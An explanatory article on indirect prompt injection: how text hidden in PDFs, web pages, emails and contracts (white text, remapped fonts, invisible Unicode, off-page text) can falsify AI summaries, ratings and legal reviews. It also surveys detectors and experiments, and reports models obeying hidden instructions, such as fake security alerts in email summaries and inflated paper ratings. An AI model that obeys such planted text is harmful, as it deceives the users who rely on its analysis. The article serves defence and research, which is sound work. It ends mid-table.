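# Hidden instructions that falsify AI summaries, customer-feedback analysis and legal document review

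## How automated analysis reads a document, and how the document can steer it

Organisations increasingly leave the first reading of a text to a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. A company may use one to summarise incoming reports, sort customer comments by topic and mood, or check a draft contract for missing clauses. In each case the text comes from an outsider, who may have a strong interest in the result. Because operators instruct the model in ordinary language, the outsider can write instructions for it into the document. If the model follows them, its summary, rating or review will be false.

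Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for placing instructions in material that a model will later read on someone else's behalf. The inserted passage is called the payload. It is often hidden text, which software extracts from the file but a person looking at the displayed page does not see. However, a payload does not have to be hidden. A visible sentence on page 40 of a contract can work just as well if only the model reads that page.

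### One file, from arrival to result

Suppose a supplier emails a three-page progress report as a PDF, and the customer's software summarizes it for a manager. The steps from the received file to the summary make up the analysis pipeline, and the first is extracting the text. As Howard explains in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026), a PDF can hold machine-readable text along with instructions for drawing characters and shapes, and software extracts that text independently of what appears on the screen. The machine-readable text lets people search a document, copy from it or have a computer read it aloud, but it can differ from what a reader sees on the page.

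How much of the visible page reaches the model depends on the service. According to *PDF support*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the system converts each page into an image and supplies both the image and the extracted text. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, one mode supplies only the extracted text. That mode uses about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for a three-page PDF, compared with about 7,000 with images, so an organisation with a hundred thousand files has a reason to prefer it. In either mode, the extracted text can include hidden text.

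Web pages have the same problem. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six planted instructions, one visible and five hidden in different ways. The extractor kept the page's text and ignored its styling, so four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days.

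Next the software assembles the prompt by putting the extracted report beside the operator's request, such as a request to summarise the report and list the risks. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with openly available models, the software then converts all the messages into a single sequence of tokens. Control tokens mark where the operator's standing directions, the user's message and the model's answer begin. The model produces its answer by continuing the sequence. In Anthropic's sample requests, the PDF and the question are in the same user message, so the marker for the user's role covers both the supplier's words and the manager's.

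In the last step, a person or a program uses the answer, and how they use it determines how much harm a false answer does. A manager may read the summary and also open the report. Or the software may copy a score into a ranking or file a contract under "no issues", and then perhaps no one ever looks at the original.

### Why the request and the document run together

Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the field's contents as data so that the database never executes them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token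 from all the tokens so far, and concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

Control tokens mark who is speaking, but they are not a reliable boundary because an outsider's text can imitate them. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points less often on three of four families of open models when the server encoded the imitated markers as ordinary text instead of genuine control tokens. This defence takes little effort, but the standard software option for it is incomplete. In 33 of the 67 configurations they examined, it did not change the markers around material that a model fetches through its tools.

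A model can mistake text for a user's request even if the text contains no forged marker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of models to estimate which role a model assigns to a passage. Passages written in the style of a user's message registered mostly as user text, even when tags marked them as outside content. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can act through software tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

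Models do not obey every instruction they read. In another test by Ye and colleagues, on models from 2025, plain injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one. Saxton's system gave the correct price for bin collections, listed the four instructions that had reached it as untrusted text, and acted on none of them. But this resistance is not guaranteed, because whether a model treats a sentence as content to analyze or an instruction to follow depends on its training and on the wording, which the attacker chooses.

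### Where the idea came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that researchers had so far assumed that an attacker types into the model directly. They introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, among other Microsoft and non-Microsoft systems. The threats they listed included models that give wrong summaries of third parties' documents and emails. The programmer Simon Willison had linked to the Bing demonstration by 1 March 2023, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (2023).

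That same month, the computer scientist Mark Riedl put white text on the white background of an academic profile page, telling Bing to mention that Riedl was an expert in time travel. Bing did so, according to a passage by Willison that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023). *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) names Riedl as the first to identify the threat of hidden prompts in documents, but *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) credits Arvind Narayanan, for a similar demonstration in the same month.

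### Misuse, lies and mistakes

Indirect prompt injection resembles several more familiar failures, including misuse of a chatbot by its own user. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes users who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar, though the dealer declined to honour the sale. Those users were the attackers, whereas the user in an indirect injection is the victim, who has asked an honest question about a third party's document.

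A false statement that contains no instruction is different from a payload. If the supplier's report overstates the number of finished units, an accurate summary repeats the falsehood, and a human reader would probably have believed it too. A payload changes how the model processes the report, and it can work without persuading any person.

It is not always clear whether a text counts as an instruction. In an experiment on product recommendations, *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) separated texts with emotional exaggeration and self-awarded first places from texts with explicit instructions, because the former look normal to a human reader and order nothing. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) describes an intermediate case in contracts: statements that contain no direct order but claim an authority over the review that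 their author does not have. A strict definition would exclude these statements, but an organisation that wants a correct review still has reason to worry about them.

Search chatbots have also made factual errors without any attacker's involvement, as Greshake and colleagues noted. If a summary omits the supplier's worst delay, the cause may be a hidden instruction or the model's own mistake, and reading the summary more carefully will not show which.

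### Who writes the text, and what they gain

The sender of an email or report wants to leave the recipient with a particular impression. The supplier above wants a summary that omits the delays, a job applicant wants a high score for a CV, and a researcher wants a kind review of a manuscript. Criminals can use the technique too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users. A fraudulent message is more likely to succeed if the assistant's summary makes it sound routine.

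In feedback analysis, the analyst reads many short texts by different people to get an overall picture. A customer may want a complaint ranked as urgent. A seller wants its product to look good, and a competitor wants it to look bad. Each of them controls only a small part of the material, so a hidden instruction has to influence how the model treats texts that other people wrote. Paeng altered one document out of 40 to test whether so small a share is enough. Paeng also raises the possibility that a competitor could plant a clumsy injection in a rival's material to make a cautious model distrust the rival.

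The opposing party in a negotiation or lawsuit has perhaps the clearest motive, since it gains when the reader loses. Heimann and colleagues consider a model used to check, for example, whether a contract contains a service-level agreement. If the model wrongly finds one, the client may sign without the protection it wanted. A hidden instruction is also easy to miss in a contract, which is long and full of legitimate commands about what each party shall do. Court filings can be exploited in a similar way, and *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to a litigant who had done so.

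In all three settings the harm is a false result that looks normal. The attacker need not steal data or break into a system. The software runs as designed, the answer has the usual length and tone, and the logs record a successful job. Most security measures address a different kind of attack, and Saxton's test illustrates the difference. Five of the six planted instructions called for an action, such as writing a file or sending an email, and Saxton could check afterwards for new files and sent mail. The sixth called only for a false answer, that the bin subscription was free. Saxton's system blocks any process that has read a web page from writing, sending or running anything. That block would stop the five actions but not the false price, because the system is meant to give answers.

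Greshake and colleagues expected the danger to be greater when users find the information hard to verify, as with large documents, which are also the ones people most want a machine to read for them.

### Measuring the effect against a clean copy

To find out whether a payload did anything, an experimenter needs a clean copy, which is the same document without the payload. Let A stand for the output that the attacker prefers. Then

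effect = P(A, given the document with the payload) − P(A, given the clean copy)

The formula uses probabilities because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The experimenter estimates these probabilities by running each version many times and counting the outcomes.

A model has to decide whether each of the two invented contracts below contains an unusual liability, and the party that drafted the contract wants the answer to be "no".

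| Invented example | "No" on the clean copy | "No" with the payload | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 30 of 100 runs | 75 of 100 runs | +45 points |
| Contract 2 | 72 of 100 runs | 75 of 100 runs | +3 points |

The attacker gets the desired answer equally often in both cases. The payload is responsible for much of that in contract 1, but in contract 2 the model would have given the answer nearly as often without it. The 3-point difference in contract 2 may be due to chance, because with 100 runs per version the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way.

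Even for contract 1, a single favourable answer therefore does not show whether the payload caused it. If the payload there never turned a "no" into a "yes", it caused 45 of the 75 favourable answers (60%), and the other 30 would have been favourable anyway.

The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that the journalist Kevin Roose hid flattering text on a personal website after chatbots had described Roose unfavourably. Within days their descriptions became more favourable, but Roose could not rule out a coincidence. The hidden text therefore also included a claim that no chatbot would plausibly invent, that Roose had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. The probability of a chatbot making this claim without the planted text is practically zero, so a single occurrence is strong evidence that the text reached the model. It is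 weaker evidence that the text caused the praise, which the chatbots might have produced for other reasons.

Howard gave two AI assistants a clean PDF of an algebra quiz and an altered copy. The two files looked the same on the page, but the altered one contained an additional problem in hidden text. Both assistants solved that problem only when they received the altered file. Because they were unlikely to do so by chance, Howard could rule out an ordinary model mistake, but one run per assistant and version was too few to estimate how often the hidden text would work.

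The same reasoning applies to the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the output changed in the way the attacker wanted. Zhan and colleagues counted a success when an agent used a tool that the attacker had named. An agent would hardly ever do that by accident, so the raw count is close to the effect. But models often write favourable summaries and give high ratings without a payload, so a raw count of those can greatly overstate the payload's effect. The effect can even be negative, as Paeng found when the same payload made some models recommend a product more often and others less often. When outputs are scores, the experimenter compares average scores instead of probabilities.

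Any inserted text might change the output, whatever it says. Testing another copy with a harmless insertion of similar length can help show whether the instruction or the mere presence of extra text caused the change. Heimann and colleagues used harmless insertions to test injection detectors, programs that classify a text as containing an injection or not. The specialised detector that best distinguished altered contracts from clean ones also reacted strongly to the harmless changes.

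### What different kinds of evidence can establish

File analysis can show that a document contains hidden instructions, and sometimes who put them there, but not that a model followed them or that the author meant to falsify a result. For example, Murray, who built a tool that searches documents for hidden prompts, found a manuscript containing a prompt apparently meant to expose reviewers who had let a model write their review.

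Controlled experiments measure the effect of hidden instructions for the particular models, documents and payloads that the experimenter chose. No other kind of evidence directly supports a claim about cause. But a payload that works in a laboratory may be one that nobody uses, and a newer model may ignore it.

A court case can document a real attempt by an identifiable person with something to gain, and its consequences. Court cases are a poor guide to undetected attempts, though, because they come to light when someone notices.

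Field studies usually undercount attempts to plant hidden instructions. Securelist searched the internet and Kaspersky's own collections for well-known phrases and found just under a thousand pages that contained them, but this method misses instructions worded differently. Lin found hidden prompts in 18 scientific preprints and calls the number a lower bound, since authors could insert a prompt for the review and delete it before publication.

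The number of falsified results depends on how often people try an injection and how much effect it has. As an invented example, if one document in 1,000 carried a payload, and a payload raised the chance of a false result by 45 percentage points on average, about one result in 2,200 would be false because of an injection. An organisation that reads thousands of harmless comments may be able to tolerate this. The average is a less reliable guide to the risk in a single valuable contract, where the other side has a strong reason to try.

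## Text hidden in files, and how well inspection finds it

### Why the page and the extracted text can differ

The drawing instructions in a PDF refer to each letter by a numeric code, and a font supplies the shape that a viewer draws for that code. A text extractor instead needs the character that each code stands for, which it usually looks up in a separate table inside the file. The PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree, as Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*.

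Word documents and web pages can use their own fonts too, so what they display can differ from their text in the same way.

### The main ways to hide text

The simplest ways to hide a sentence are to match its colour to the background or to shrink it until it looks like a speck or a thin line. A text extractor usually returns the sentence in full, because it decodes the characters without checking how they look. An author can also place text outside the visible area of the page. Liu and Ming tested ten programs that both display and extract PDF text. Nine of them returned white text on a white background, but only three returned off-page text.

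Other methods hide text using the file format's own display settings. The text can be fully transparent, lie behind an image or belong to a layer that is switched off. All ten programs returned the transparent text.

File viewers don't display comments or metadata, such as a programmer's notes in the source of a web page or a document's properties. A model receives them only if the extractor includes them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on websites, counts text in these places as invisible by definition. For text in the body of a page, the researchers loaded the page in a browser, waited 30 seconds for it to finish rendering, and checked the text's size and contrast and whether anything covered it.

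HTML attributes are settings attached to an element of a web page. They can hide a paragraph or contain text themselves, such as an image description for blind users. A text extractor that discards the styling keeps the hidden paragraph, as in Saxton's test.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters. One group duplicates the basic Latin character set, as Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) illustrates, so an author can hide a sentence inside a visible one. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Models with no tools and no hint about the hidden text followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of runs. With a code-running tool but still no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. It reached 98 to 100% for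 some combinations when the model had the tool and the operator's directions explained how to decode the characters. Someone who controls only the document cannot normally add such directions, so the low figures are the relevant ones for document analysis, at least for models of that generation (GPT-5.2 was among the newest).

A remapped font changes the text that software extracts without changing what the reader sees. Liu and Ming trace the idea to *PDF Mirage* (2017), which used it against online services. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*. *Noroboto*, a May 2026 article by the legal software maker Tritium, describes a contract that shows Maryland as the governing law while the underlying text says Delaware. Every AI platform in the test reported Delaware for the Word version, and most did for the PDF. The most capable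 models did better when the font scrambled the whole document, because they detected the garbled text and converted the pages to images to read instead, whereas a single changed word left no obvious sign of a problem.

A web page can also show the user text that an AI assistant does not receive. In March 2026 the security company LayerX did this with a custom web font, so the assistant could give dangerous advice about the page. All the affected vendors except Microsoft told LayerX that this was outside the scope of their model security.

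An author can also attach replacement text to a visible word in a PDF. This feature is meant for accessibility, but some extractors return the replacement instead of the word. Alternatively, the PDF can store the parts of a page in a different order from the one people read them in. An extractor may then join a number in one column to the wrong label in another, even though every word is visible.

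| Method | What the reader sees | What the extractor returns | Does reading only the page image remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colour, tiny size | Blank space, a speck or a line | Usually the full text | Usually, but software can read some text that is too faint for people |
| Position off the page | Nothing | The text, with some tools | Yes |
| Invisible rendering | Nothing, or the object on top | Usually the text | Yes |
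| Comments and metadata | Nothing on the page | The text, if the tool includes these fields | Yes |
| HTML attributes | An ordinary web page | Often the hidden text | Yes |
| Invisible Unicode characters | An ordinary sentence | The sentence plus the invisible characters | Yes |
| Remapped fonts, replacement text | One wording | Another wording, with many tools | Yes |

The Maryland contract contains no instruction, so it is not a prompt injection in the strict sense, but the same methods can carry instructions.

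### How much hidden text reaches the models

Liu and Ming built test files for 25 such methods and sent them to seven commercial AI services in March 2026. The altered text contained harmless false claims and answers, and a method counted as working if the model repeated the false claim or answer in at least one of ten attempts. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods worked on each service. In the summary tests, 65 of the 69 successful combinations of method and service worked at least eight times out of ten. They also ran clean copies 1,260 times, and the false claim or answer never appeared.

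The software that prepares the file seems to matter more than the model. Three Claude models of very different capability were vulnerable to the same 15 methods. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's own interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. An organisation that tests a model through one route therefore cannot assume the result holds for another route.

Filters catch text hidden by some methods but not others. OpenDataLoader, an extraction tool that advertises protection against hidden prompts, removed near-zero-size text and switched-off layers but let through white and transparent text. The Kimi service mostly suppressed standalone hidden paragraphs. When a few hidden characters were attached to a visible reference code, however, it often missed them, and they were enough to change its answer.

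### Reading the page as an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. Many newer models can also read the image directly. With either method, text that leaves no mark on the page cannot reach the model if it receives only the image or the OCR output.

Anthropic's service does not meet that condition because it also supplies the extracted text. In Gemini 3's web chat, none of Liu and Ming's 25 methods worked on files of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120 pages. The service had apparently switched to extracted text, perhaps to save money, without telling the user.

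OCR software can also read text that a person would miss. Murray found that it could read almost-white text on a white background, and had to blur low-contrast areas to bring its results closer to what a person would see.

An instruction visible on the page survives the conversion, but how often the model obeys it depends on whether the model receives an image or a transcript. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested this on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B with 89 documents. The instructions told the model to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format. It obeyed in 71.0% of cases when it received the original text, 41.8% when it received an OCR transcript, and 1.1% when it received the page image. Giving a model an OCR transcript is therefore a good defence against hidden text but a poor one against visible instructions.

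In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) think that models are less likely to obey instructions in images because developers teach them to follow instructions mainly through text. Fixed attack texts made GPT-5.4 mini call the attacker's chosen tool in 75% of document tests, but in none after the untrusted text was converted to images. Results varied much more between models when the researchers pooled attacks from automated searches and seven human experts. Converting the text to images cut the success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These attacks aimed to trigger actions. Liu and colleagues ran tests closer to the problem of false answers and also found large differences between models. An instruction to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase still worked in 78.0% of image runs on Qwen, compared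 with about 1% or less on the five other models.

This protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions in images, and attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Developers who want models to operate computer screens have a reason to do similar training. Converting pages to images also adds no protection if the document is a scan, because a visible instruction in it is already an image.

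Using images instead of text can also reduce a model's accuracy. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen's score with images was 62% of its score with text, although three of the other five models scored no lower with images.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

An inspector can also keep the extracted text and compare it with the visible page. Murray's tool PhantomLint first looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical attack phrases. It then makes an image of the small area where each suspicious passage should appear, runs OCR on it, and reports any suspicious words missing from the OCR output. This test doesn't depend on how the text was hidden. PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in each of 26 artificial documents, which covered nine kinds of hiding, including remapped fonts.

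To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, after OCR had failed on foreign letters or very small print. That is a false positive rate of about 0.09%, although with only three cases the true rate for such papers could be from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The conference's organisers had earlier reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

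Murray also collected 119 real documents that contained prompts. The prompt was hidden in 113 of them: 65 CVs, 42 preprints, three blog posts, two theses and a book chapter. Most of the CVs contained instructions to recommend hiring the candidate, and one thesis contained a prompt apparently meant to ruin any summary of it. PhantomLint detected at least part of the hidden prompt in all 113 documents and flagged none of the six with visible prompts.

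The 100% recall overstates how well PhantomLint finds hidden text. Murray found most of these documents by searching Google for phrases known from earlier hidden prompts, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases. A hidden sentence in a contract that merely stated that liability was capped would probably not resemble any of them, in which case the tool would not compare it with the page.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that more than 90% of the hidden insertions they found contained no explicit instruction. Many were just lists of skills. Their two detectors therefore look for text that readers can't easily see before considering its wording. One picks out text that is tiny, faint or leaves almost no ink on the page, then asks a language model whether each excerpt is an attempt at manipulation or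 an accident. The other gives a model the page images and the extracted text and asks what is missing from the images. The recruiting company hireEZ uses both. One weakness is that the judging model has to read the suspicious text, so an attacker could try to influence its verdict too.

Running time is another constraint. PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop. At that rate, a hundred thousand papers would take about 79 days. Liu and Ming's scanner, which examines only the file's structure, took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for OCR of every page.

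### Training a detector on generated files

A detector can also learn from examples, but this requires many files already known to either contain hidden instructions or be harmless. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these, 9,774 contained a hidden instruction. The other 19,548 were harmless and included altered copies of the same base documents. Without such copies, a detector could score well just by noticing that someone had modified a file.

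They kept all versions of a base document on the same side of the split between training and testing, so no detector had trained on a near-copy of a test file. The test set had 2,919 files, 973 of them injected. Their main detector is a hybrid that combines features of the file, such as the amount of off-page or tiny text, with the extracted words. It caught 971 of the injected files and wrongly flagged 78 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged files that really were injected, was therefore 971 out of 1,049, or 92.6%, and recall was 99.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

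F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.960

| Detector | What it uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word model (TF-IDF) | Extracted text | 1.000 |
| Hybrid | Cleaned text and file features | 0.960 |
| XGBoost | File structure | 0.651 |
| Rule baseline | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression | File structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |

The word model at the top of the table weights words by how typical they are of a document. Its perfect score is misleading. The program that generated the attacks put a fixed marker around every payload so that the researchers could check that it was there. Their audit found that these markers and other artificial phrases, which a real attacker would not include, were among the evidence the model relied on most. The researchers removed the known markers from the text before testing the hybrid, and the same audit found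 that it used none.

File structure alone was a weak signal for detecting injections. Because a third of the test files were injected, a detector that flagged every file would have an F1 of 0.5, and logistic regression on structural features did almost no better. This is probably because the altered harmless copies have many of the same structural traces as the injected files, so a detector needs the words to tell them apart. PromptGuard, an existing classifier from Meta that uses only the words, caught just 25% of the injected files.

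The hybrid also scored the injected file higher than its altered harmless copy in all 973 pairs. This has limited practical use, because an organisation that receives a contract has no matching copy to compare it with. It has to set a threshold, and both files in a pair can score above it. With a threshold, the hybrid classified 95.9% of the paired files correctly, making about 80 errors in 1,946 files. This implies that nearly all the 78 false alarms were on altered copies, about 8% of which it flagged, rather than on untouched originals. Real documents that someone has merged, stamped or edited might therefore cause more false alarms than clean ones.

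Real collections will also contain a much smaller share of injected files. Suppose again that one document in 1,000 carries a payload. If the hybrid's overall false positive rate stayed at 4%, it would raise about 100 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones in 100,000 documents. PhantomLint's rate would produce about 92 false alarms.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their result carries over to real files. All their documents were artificial and one page long, and a single program made all the attacks. They did not test scans or attackers who adapt to the detector. In separate tests, they left whole types of attack out of training, and the hybrid did badly on some of them. When an acrostic spelled out the message, the hybrid ranked the injected file above its harmless copy in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

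### Innocent hidden text and visible instructions

Many legitimate files contain text that does not appear on the page. A searchable scan is usually an image with an invisible OCR layer behind it. Accessible documents include hidden descriptions of pictures for people who cannot see them, and a reused template may contain old text in white. Graves warns that deleting all zero-width characters, which are invisible, would damage Indic scripts and some emoji.

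Liu and Ming ran their structural scanner on ordinary documents to see how often it would flag them. Among 4,722 academic papers, 6.8% triggered a high-confidence warning about fonts. They checked 30 of these warnings by hand, and all came from harmless effects of common typesetting software. Warnings about hidden text were much rarer, appearing for 0.11% of the papers and 0.48% of 5,000 PDFs from the web. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to select files for a closer check rather than to reject them.

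Comparing a file's hidden text with its visible text helps with some of these cases. A rule against invisible text would flag every searchable scan, but a comparison passes a scan whose OCR layer matches the image. An image description fails the comparison even when it is accurate, so someone has to judge whether it belongs in the file.

The opposite error, missing a harmful instruction, is harder to fix. If an instruction appears both on the page and in the extracted text, the comparison shows no difference. Murray intended this, because an article about prompt injection may quote many attack phrases and should not cause an alarm. But a visible instruction can also mislead a model. In a contract, it can even look like an ordinary clause, in which case inspecting the file's structure and appearance won't reveal it.

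## Experiments on AI summaries and AI scores

Only experiments can show whether a model follows hidden text in its input. Most of these experiments measure scores, because a changed score is easy to detect. Summaries are harder to assess because someone has to read them and decide whether they are false.

### Summaries of emails

In July 2025 a researcher showed that hidden text could make Google's Gemini add a fake security alert to its summary of an email. According to IT Brew's *In summary*, the sender had written the instruction in white text with a font size of zero, and the alert gave contact details for a bogus support line. Five days later Kev Breen of the security company Immersive reproduced the trick, although this time the summary began by mentioning a hidden warning in the email's signature. Google said it was constantly strengthening its defences, and its spokesperson had not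 yet seen criminals use the method. Neither trial shows how often the trick would succeed.

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, published by the security company Forcepoint in August 2026, describes a test by Gibney with a clean copy and repeated runs. Gibney built a simple program that sends an email's headers and body to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a short request to summarise them. The model received 1,009 characters, of which the recipient could see only 537. The hidden text gave a different date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, and included an instruction not to mention the hidden notice. Gibney decided before the first run which details would count as a success.

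All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and amount. They also left out the contact person and the deadline, which appeared in all ten summaries of the clean email. None contained any sign of a contradiction or a hidden notice, so a manager who read only the summary would have had no reason to be suspicious.

Gibney set the program's temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness in how the model chooses each word. The ten successful runs were therefore close to repeats of one another. They show that this payload worked reliably on this email, but they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Gibney also points out that the program had none of the recommended safeguards, and that the test does not separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of its wording.

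### Summaries of web pages and uploaded files

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, used many more documents. They made 141 pairs of web pages, such as blog posts, product listings and privacy policies, and hid an instruction in the code of only one page in each pair. Two open models wrote a one-paragraph summary of each page. Verma and Yadav read each model's summaries of 140 altered pages and judged that the instruction had influenced 41 of Llama 4 Scout's (29%) and 22 of Gemma 9B's (16%). Nearly all the successes came from three of the eight hiding methods: page descriptions in the metadata, programmers' comments and transparent text.

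A hidden instruction can change a summary without making it false. In one of Verma and Yadav's examples, the instruction made a model summarise a page of customer reviews in pirate language, but the summary still described the page correctly. They also measured how similar the clean and altered summaries were, but did not compare two summaries of the same clean page, so these figures cannot separate the instruction's effect from a model's ordinary variation.

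Instructions that people have put on real websites were much less effective. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 100 of them by giving the pages to 13 models in four formats. Researchers read all 5,200 summaries and found that the models had followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models followed it in 4.2% of runs and commercial models in 0.6%. The commercial models also pointed out the injection in a quarter of their runs. Among the four formats, the rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the models received only the page's plain text.

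One reason for the gap is that these researchers counted a success only if the model followed the instruction instead of summarising the page, while Verma and Yadav counted any visible influence. Some of the four formats also leave out parts of the page where website owners put instructions, so the model never saw the instructions in those parts.

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) put one visible instruction in the middle of a Word document, uploaded it to seven services and asked for a summary or a similar task. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four types of instruction, while ChatGPT (with GPT-4o) and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none. Three of the types would be fairly easy to notice, because the service refuses the task, outputs an unrelated sentence or sends the user to a website. The fourth, which is the closest to a falsified summary, told the model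 to describe the document as outdated and mostly useless. It worked on five of the seven services, more than any other type. Lian and colleagues recorded each combination of service and instruction only as followed or blocked, although Kimi's answers varied between identical tests.

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test of consumer AI assistants. The testers invented a brand of earbuds, published a review page about it, and gave twelve assistants the page's address with an ordinary buyer's question. Text positioned off the screen told any assistant to call the earbuds the best available and to add a code. Each assistant received a separate copy of the page with a different code, and the server's records showed which assistants had fetched their copies.

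Nine did so, and one of them, Mistral, obeyed, adding the praise and the code to an otherwise fair summary. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the attempt. The success rate is therefore one in nine rather than one in twelve. Nearly every assistant had only one run, so a repeat could easily give a different count.

The same page included an unsupported claim that the battery stopped holding a charge after about three months. Four of the eight assistants that answered from the page repeated this as fact, so an ordinary lie misled more assistants than the hidden instruction did. Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot answered without fetching the page. Meta AI invented a buying guide, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name. Without the server's records, a tester might have blamed the page for these errors.

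An AI assistant can refuse hidden instructions and still act on other hidden text. The altered quiz in Howard's November 2026 test concealed several requests besides the sixth problem, including one to identify the model and one involving a cryptographic signature. Neither Claude nor Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, visibly carried out those two requests. Both noted in their answer sheets that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page, but they solved it anyway. Codex did so right after stating that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

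The extra problem probably got through because it looked like the rest of the quiz. A hidden paragraph of false figures in a supplier's report could get through for the same reason, as the false claims in Liu and Ming's test files often did. Claude and Codex told the user where the problem came from, which gives a careful reader a chance to object, but this doesn't help when a program copies the answer into a database.

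### Omissions and additions

The number of false summaries an experimenter finds depends on what counts as false. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines AI summaries of logs, the automatic records of computer activity that security teams search for signs of an attack. An intruder can plant text in the logs to influence the model that summarises them. One type of planted text, which imitated the log's structure, hardly ever led to a summary that explicitly described the log as harmless. But in 96% of cases the summary omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A check for explicit all-clears would have missed nearly all of these. When the operator limited the model to fixed answer templates, the rate fell to 38%. Classifications of the same kind of material were much harder to falsify than summaries.

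*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with small open models and long documents. On Llama 3.1 8B, simple payloads raised the share of scientific papers rated 8 or 9 out of 9 from 3% to 100%, and the share of job applicants shortlisted from 7% to 100%. The same types of payload succeeded on only 20 to 25% of emails, where the attacker wanted a particular link to appear in the summary. The link never appeared in summaries of clean emails.

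The choice of goal probably explains much of the contradiction. Adding a link has nothing to do with summarising, whereas every summary leaves things out, so a payload that asks for an omission asks for something the model already does. The omission is also the worse problem for an organisation, because readers can see a stray link but can't see that a delay has been left out. Stronger wording narrowed the difference between the tasks. When the payload was disguised as a message from someone in authority, the link appeared in 70% of the summaries.

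### Ratings of scientific papers

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, publishes its submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers, so researchers can also compare a model's ratings with those of human reviewers. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more favours acceptance.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Each model received three versions of each paper: the original, one with a short insertion that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and one with an insertion that did the opposite. The table gives the share of papers that each of five models rated 6 or higher.

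| Model | Criticism | No insertion | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 14% | 17% |

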